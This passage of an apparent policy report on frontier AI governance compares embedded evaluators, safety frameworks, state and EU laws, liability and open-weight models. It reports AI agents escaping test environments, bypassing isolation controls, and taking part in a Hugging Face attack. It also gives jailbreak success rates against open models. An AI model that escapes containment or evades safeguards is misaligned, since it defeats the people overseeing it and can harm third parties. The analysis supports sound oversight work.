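The terms below for METR come from 春夏冬. Those for Apollo Research come from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from Mowshowitz, and those for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
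| Access | About what Anthropic's risk staff see, without customer data, legally privileged material or model designs | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
| Limits on publishing | No veto by Anthropic | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about internal-only models |
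| Redactions | Only in categories set in advance, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three evaluators can say publicly how the restrictions affected their work. Transluce will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will see what the public version leaves out.

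OpenAI copied the practice about nine weeks later, in a weaker form. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Employees are unlikely to raise concerns about management on those terms. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

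Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge. Apollo had argued in September that meaningful testing requires the same access an employee has, but seven weeks later it accepted less. Evaluators can't work without developers' permission, so they have little bargaining power unless a rival developer offers better terms or a government requires them.

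METR's work at Anthropic shows that evaluators will publish unwelcome conclusions. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning behavior their developers don't intend. METR agreed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, according to 春夏冬. It gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. After reading the unpublished version of Anthropic's report, METR concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested.

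METR did that review under older terms that let Anthropic block publication, though Anthropic didn't do so. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR was free to publish this disagreement, but its companion report contained redactions, so readers had to trust METR's judgment on much of the reasoning.

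Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before there is anything to audit. Companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, though OpenAI's definition of a safety claim is a step toward that. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, so even an evaluator with perfect access could only give an opinion on that question.

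Paying evaluators is another obstacle. Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't depend financially on the company it evaluates, and would like a pooled or government fund to pay. Neither exists, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

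Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers publicly known to have taken this step. Google and Meta took part in METR's one-month assessment last winter, but that is easier for a company to accept than a permanent visitor.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model shows how the spread of a practice can stall. Suppose the first of five developers would adopt embedded evaluators on its own, the second once one other had, the third once two others had, and so on. All five would eventually adopt them. But if the third were slightly more reluctant and waited for three others, adoption would stop at two. A rule that required only the third to adopt them would then lead the fourth and fifth to follow voluntarily. The thresholds are invented, but they show why two adopters don't prove that the rest will follow, and why a law that reaches only some followers could still influence others.

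### Safety frameworks and the Seoul deadline

Safety frameworks have had three years to spread. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, models with more dangerous capabilities would need stronger security and safeguards.

| Company | First safety framework | Months after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
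| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | 17 and 23 |
| Zhipu | None by June 2026 | More than 32 |

Followers match a leader's capabilities within a few months, but Meta and xAI took about a year and a half to publish even a first safety document.

A government deadline seems to have influenced the companies behind the leaders more than Anthropic's example did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included followers from several countries, such as Amazon, Meta, xAI, Cohere, Mistral and Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a framework defining intolerable risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the intolerable level.

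Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their safety frameworks in the days around the Paris summit, which was the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then. It promised a final version within three months but took six. Mistral and Zhipu missed the deadline. No company was penalized, so those that met the deadline must have done so to avoid embarrassment, which matters less to a company that few people are watching.

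Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. For securing model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may protect their weights well without describing how, so the low scores are better evidence that companies disclose little about their security than that their security is weak.

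*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The idea of having a framework had therefore spread much more thoroughly than the best practices within them, even though every framework was public and copying would have taken little research.

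A company with a good framework may also fail to follow it on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the first report on its safety tests about three weeks later. Neither study measured whether the promises changed what companies did, which would require comparing those companies with ones that had made no promises.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several safety frameworks now let a company loosen its requirements if its competitors are less careful. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective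 than the other developer.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommends some precautions to the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society only if every relevant developer takes them. Google's own adoption of them may therefore depend on whether other developers adopt similar precautions.

The reasoning has some merit for abilities that anyone can already download. But it is much weaker for a model that might act against its developer, because each additional uncontrolled system adds a danger, however many already exist. The clauses also give followers a lot of influence over leaders. AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5, and anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. On a plain reading, such a release could already meet the first condition in OpenAI's clause.

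Anthropic gradually loosened its promise to pause training. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause whenever its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general commitment to stop unilaterally. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the strongest safeguards in the second category. According to Time, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic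 stopped training models.

The condition about being ahead matters because the leading companies often change places. A company that is overtaken loses its obligation to delay just when it is most tempted to hurry. In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing regular risk reports, which METR has been reviewing. The public can now learn more about the danger but has less assurance that Anthropic will stop in response, even though it did postpone a training run in November.

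### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Mascellino describes the four layers of control it asks for. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure the models don't break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved.

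The design is sensible and similar to how banks arrange their risk controls, but the accord sets no deadline or penalty. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu, while David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

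A loose shared promise can also make it easier to back away from a stricter one. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented its four assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge of employee-like access. The accord calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator, so a six-week pilot could plausibly satisfy it.

Signing the accord is weak evidence that a company is careful, since the AI developers that signed range from a C+ to an F in the Future of Life Institute's index. Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral and Zhipu all signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but have not signed the accord, and neither has any other Chinese developer. Governments obtained the Seoul commitments from companies in several countries, with a deadline. The accord, which the White House obtained two years later when models were far more capable, covers only six American companies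 and has no deadline.

### How two other industries policed themselves

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a reactor joined. INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other utilities to inspect each plant about every two years. It rates each plant, and chief executives have learned at a yearly meeting how they compared with their peers.

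Utilities had strong reasons to listen to INPO. A federal law made every nuclear utility help pay for a serious accident at any plant, and the utilities' mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered INPO's ratings. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study, also stresses the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticized the managers for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left.

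The average American reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. The commission also tightened its rules over the same period, so INPO was responsible for only part of the decline.

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical manufacturers' association adopted a program called Responsible Care. Members had to accept its principles and report on their own progress, but for years the association didn't require outside checks of those reports or expel anyone for poor performance.

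*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the reported toxic emissions of companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with those of other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for the size and type of each facility. Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and then improved more slowly than nonmembers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later estimated that members' plants raised their pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants owned by nonmembers. A program without sanctions seems to have attracted companies that needed a better reputation and then required little of them.

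| | INPO | Responsible Care in its first decade | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every reactor operator | Members of one trade association | Six signatories of the accord |
| Outside inspection | Compulsory and regular | Not required | Promised by the signatories, on terms each company negotiates |
| Pressure on a poor performer | Peers, insurer and regulator | Little | Press, staff and customers |
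| Competition among members | Little | Strong | Very strong |

As in the nuclear industry, a disaster at one AI company would damage all of them, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. But despite the nuclear industry's shared interest, Peach Bottom's managers didn't fall into line until a regulator closed the plant. The accord has no regulator or insurer behind it, which makes it more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program. The accord's main improvement on that program is its embedded evaluators, who can see more than a company reports about itself.

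Competition makes INPO's method hard for AI companies to copy. American utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so an engineer from another utility could inspect a control room without learning anything that would help win customers away. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic's training runs would learn what Anthropic most wants to hide. AI companies therefore need inspectors who don't work for a rival, and Anthropic doesn't show even those inspectors its model designs.

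## Which developers the law reaches

A law can bind a developer that would never have volunteered, but lawmakers first have to decide which developers it covers. The threshold has to be low enough to include followers a few months behind the leaders, but high enough to avoid burdening thousands of companies whose models couldn't cause a catastrophe.

### Four ways to pick out a developer

Most laws on frontier AI use training compute as the first test of which developers they cover. A company can estimate before training starts how many operations a model will take, and so whether the law will apply. Compute is also expensive enough that a high threshold leaves out small firms. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. But compute is only a rough guide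 to what a model can do.

Revenue shows which companies can afford lawyers, auditors and safety staff. It is a poor guide to danger, because a company can raise large sums from investors before it earns anything. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product.

Capability is closest to what lawmakers worry about. For example, a law could cover any model that can break into a well-defended network unaided. But nobody knows whether a model qualifies until someone has tested it, and by then the company has trained it and may already be using it. The developer also usually runs the tests, and it has a reason not to test thoroughly.

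Whether a law covers a foreign company depends on where the company sells. A government can set conditions for anyone who offers a model to its residents, wherever the model was trained. A company can avoid those conditions by not offering the model there, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama models from the European Union. Rules about sales are also hard to apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research.

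### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, classifies developers by compute and revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

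Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Developers also may not punish safety staff for reporting such dangers to the authorities. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally.

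Under California's SB 53, a large developer that violates its own safety framework now breaks the law. But the company writes the framework, and it can weaken its promises if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. In February, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, and nothing in SB 53 prevented this. The law also doesn't allow California to stop a release or a training run.

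Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause applies only to large developers. Anthropic currently takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. If a company gains $100 million by breaking a rule and has a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to remove the incentive. SB 53 therefore relies mostly on publicity and on companies' reluctance to break the law openly.

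Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began during an evaluation, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that the law didn't require it to report the attack.

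New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered models distilled from those models at a compute cost above $5 million, which could have caught followers that copy a leader cheaply. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version adopts California's two tiers instead. California's definition has no distillation clause, and a distilled model's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the original model.

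The act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a company can't avoid it by training elsewhere. Its duties resemble California's, but incident reports are due within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, although the governor's office had announced up to $3 million for repeat violations. The bigger difference from California's law may be the role of New York's Department of Financial Services, which gets broad power to write rules as well as enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department can therefore fill gaps in the law without waiting for the legislature.

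### The European Union and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act covers any general-purpose model that a company puts on the European market, wherever it was trained. The developer must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-weight models.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. It must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having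 systemic risk, based on evidence such as its abilities and number of users.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's current revenue, the maximum would be about $2.4 billion, a significant sum even for a leading developer.

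California makes developers publish reports on their websites, whereas the EU requires them to send similar disclosures to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Researchers and customers can use a public report, but a developer can include more commercial secrets in a confidential one.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show they meet the act's requirements. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and to send the Commission a report on each systemic-risk model before release. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and they normally have to use outside evaluators.

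All three leaders signed the whole code, as did Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and said other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included no Chinese developers.

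As with the White House accord, a signature is weak evidence of care. xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta, which refused to sign, has a better safety grade. The act still applies to companies that refuse, and they must show in some other way that they comply.

### Which followers are inside

Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders mostly have to estimate which models the laws cover. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which is above every threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well below California's.

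The Chinese models of 2025 used less training compute, with DeepSeek's V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B each below half the EU's threshold. A larger model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would cross that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens of training and California's after about 167 trillion. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so a strong Chinese model could easily cross the EU's threshold but not California's.

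| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk, or designation |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report on models and incidents | Similar, with rules from a financial regulator | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure weights |
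| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, with up to $3 million announced for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August |
| Followers probably inside | xAI, Meta, Amazon | xAI, Meta, Amazon | xAI, Meta, Amazon, Mistral |
| Followers or models outside the heaviest duties | Cohere, Mistral, the Chinese models of 2025 | The same | DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, unless designated |

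Cohere and Mistral are outside the top tier of California's law because each had less than $500 million in revenue in 2025. Either could move into it if its revenue grows enough and it trains a model above the compute threshold.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose a leader trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in December 2026. California's law covers it. If the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold a year, a follower can match the model after about seven and a half months with 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold, and with fewer after that. By December 2027 the follower needs 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and by December 2029 only 7.4 × 10²⁴, which is also below the EU's threshold.

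Real followers may reach that point sooner. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's score within six months with about an eleventh of the compute. A follower that did as well against the leader in this example would need only 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations by the middle of 2027. Its model would have much the same abilities as one that California regulates, but the follower would not be a frontier developer under California's law.

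Lawmakers could lower the threshold each year to keep up. If California divided its threshold by three every year from December 2026, it would be 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations three years later. Training at that scale costs about $5 million at the chip prices above, so the law would reach far more companies, many of them with models for narrow commercial uses. It might be better to keep the compute threshold for the leaders and add a capability test for models below it, much as the EU's power of designation does. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also favored combining compute with other measures in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert study that preceded SB 53.

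California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised this weakness when he vetoed an earlier safety bill in 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

SB 53's opening findings say the law aims to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledge that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, keeping them focused on developers "at the frontier". As leaders use more compute, the department could therefore recommend a higher threshold, which would leave out more of the developers behind them.

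### The proposals of autumn 2026

After the summer's attacks, Newsom ordered state agencies to propose stronger rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, wrote that the rules were to include outside evaluators at AI companies, reporting of incidents like the recent hackings, and a "kill switch", which had been part of the bill Newsom vetoed.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the recommendations, which came out on November 18. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of letting each company write its own, and would require independent testing throughout training and use. It could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement.

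Standards for "all AI companies" would cover the trailing developers that SB 53 leaves out, although the legislature would still have to decide how much to require of small companies. A shutdown order would work best on a closed model.

Newsom had already signed two laws that could supply the inspectors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. With such standards, evaluators might not have to negotiate separate terms with each company. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

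Congress has moved more slowly. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's national standards for risk management, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Scott Franklin, another sponsor, said the bill targeted only a "handful of companies". The bill would therefore do more to check whether the leaders are careful than to bind the followers. *11 AI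 Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill defines the banned systems by their capabilities, so a developer behind the leaders could not avoid the ban by using less compute. But this approach needs an exact definition, and the magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use.

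Amodei's November outline falls between these two bills. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they would have to admit embedded evaluators (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The outline keeps the outside testing and incident reports from Amodei's June proposal, but the government could now block training runs and internal deployments as well as releases. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions.

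The outline improves on SB 53 by covering dangers that arise before a model goes on sale and by letting someone other than the company decide whether a risk is acceptable. But its duties apply to "frontier" companies, so whether it reaches developers behind the leaders depends on how Congress defines "frontier".

Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let Congress override state laws on frontier AI only on the specific points federal law covers. He sees more room for a single national rule on matters such as deepfakes and child safety. Companies that prefer uniform rules reasonably object to the cost of meeting fifty sets of requirements, but states can copy each other's definitions, as New York has done.

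Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, including many Republicans.

### Whether the rules protect the incumbents

A rule that costs every developer the same amount hurts small developers most. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annualized revenue but about 2% of the $240 million that Cohere reported at the end of 2025. If that cost drove out developers behind the leaders, the leaders would gain customers in addition to the safety benefit.

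Supporters of the American laws reply that the thresholds already protect small firms. A company that trains with 10²⁶ operations has probably spent more than $100 million on compute, so it can afford to publish a list of basic facts, and only companies with more than $500 million in revenue need a full safety framework. But Built In's *Will California's New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?* argues that the revenue test lets lean start-ups take risks without oversight, even though frontier-level compute is becoming easier to get. Lawmakers who exempt more small companies to protect competition may therefore also exempt more of the dangerous developers behind the leaders.

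Lawmakers could reduce the cost of the duty instead of removing it. A government could pay for tests of dangerous abilities, or run them itself, and require every developer whose model might have those abilities to take part. A small company would still have to delay a model that failed, but it wouldn't have to build its own team to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

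Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, is among those who object to incumbents writing the rules. A leading developer can recommend whatever it already does, such as hosting embedded evaluators, so that it has to change little under the law while its rivals have to catch up. This concern became more concrete in December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had turned its framework into legislative text at the request of some congressional offices. Amodei said he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond what it was supposed to do.

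Cohere has an interest too, since it would benefit from light rules for smaller developers. But it signed the EU's code, which suggests that a company of its size can accept some safety duties. Anthropic's proposals would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs. Neither company's motives determine whether a rule is good. Lawmakers can ask whether the rule addresses a real danger, whether a smaller company could meet it by different means, and whether people with no stake in a developer helped to write it. Outside academics advised California on its November recommendations, so Gomez's objection applies less to those recommendations than to a text drafted by Anthropic's staff.

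### Whether liability could do the job

Some critics of regulation would rather let courts make careless developers pay for the harm they cause. Liability needs no compute threshold, so it can reach a company of any size, and it leaves developers free to find the cheapest way to prevent harm. California's suit against OpenAI is the first major test of liability for a loss of control.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

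According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. It said it was tightening those controls and that the attack hadn't affected its customers' data. The court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

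Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and apply to all kinds of businesses. The state could bring the same claims against a follower that used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These laws can cover some of the developers that the thresholds miss, at least those within reach of a California court.

The total penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how the court counts violations. Each violation of the unfair competition law carries a penalty of up to $2,500 for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. The total would be at most $400,000 if the court counted only the 80 incidents, but it could reach billions if the court counted every person whom OpenAI had misled about safety. Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he alleges, and that order could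 matter more than either sum. It would in effect set safety rules for OpenAI but not for its rivals.

Liability works least well for the worst disasters. Suppose a start-up with $200 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected payment is at most $2 million. The law professor Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. It leaves small followers with less reason to be careful than leaders, which have much more to lose. Governments could require insurance that covers the difference, but some insurers are trying to exclude AI claims from their policies.

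Liability is also slow. Bonta sued four months after the attack, longer than the three-month lead over the best open-weight model, and a judgment could take years. Victims may struggle to collect from a foreign company with no assets in the United States, or to show which developer was at fault if somebody altered a downloaded model before using it.

In Gan's race model, laboratories hurry mostly because they are competing for commercial leadership. Making them pay for harm to others would offset that pressure only if the expected damages outweighed the prize for winning.

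Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and says a company that complies with AI law should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz also thinks liability is vital but not enough. The suit against OpenAI supports combining liability with regulation. Investigators learned about dozens of undisclosed incidents through a subpoena, after an attack had made the news. A broader reporting rule would have required OpenAI to tell the state about the incidents as they happened, perhaps early enough for someone to ask whether the test environment was secure.

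## What open-weight models do to agreements among developers

Laws and promises work best on a developer that still controls its model. Once a company has published a model's weights, a later promise, court order or change of mind affects only the models it hasn't published yet.

### What a developer can't take back

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. In December Anthropic said it would block all its customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports both decisions. Both restrictions were possible because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic or its partners control. Moonshot couldn't similarly restrict the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

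Moonshot can't watch what people do with those copies either. Anthropic could count the exchanges in the distillation campaigns against it because they passed through its own service. A downloaded model leaves records only on its user's machines, so investigators may never learn that it was used in an attack. Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai) acknowledged in August that it wouldn't be able to control how people used or modified its GLM-5.3 model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

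A model's refusals don't last either, because anyone who has the weights can train it further. Researchers have found it easy to make a safe open model comply with harmful requests this way. Many users wouldn't need to retrain the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but the British government's AISI got a similar result with another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the hacking tasks it was given.

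### What official tests have found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese open-weight models since 2025. Its first evaluation, described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek's lagged in performance, cost and security. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

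The tests have become more demanding since then. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model had to build the most powerful attack it could. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, and the best American model, Claude Mythos Preview, earned 57%.

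GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, and none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it while it worked as an agent. But it never refused when given ten tasks that asked it to build attacks without saying why. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI treats these figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because nobody had retrained it before the tests.

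Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July, and UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it together. K3 scored 32% on the browser flaws but never gained full control of a target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Three months later, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which did slightly better than Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on a newer network.

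| Open model | Task | Its result | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Build attacks from 41 browser flaws (share of points) | 21% | GPT-5.5: 41%, Mythos Preview: 57% |
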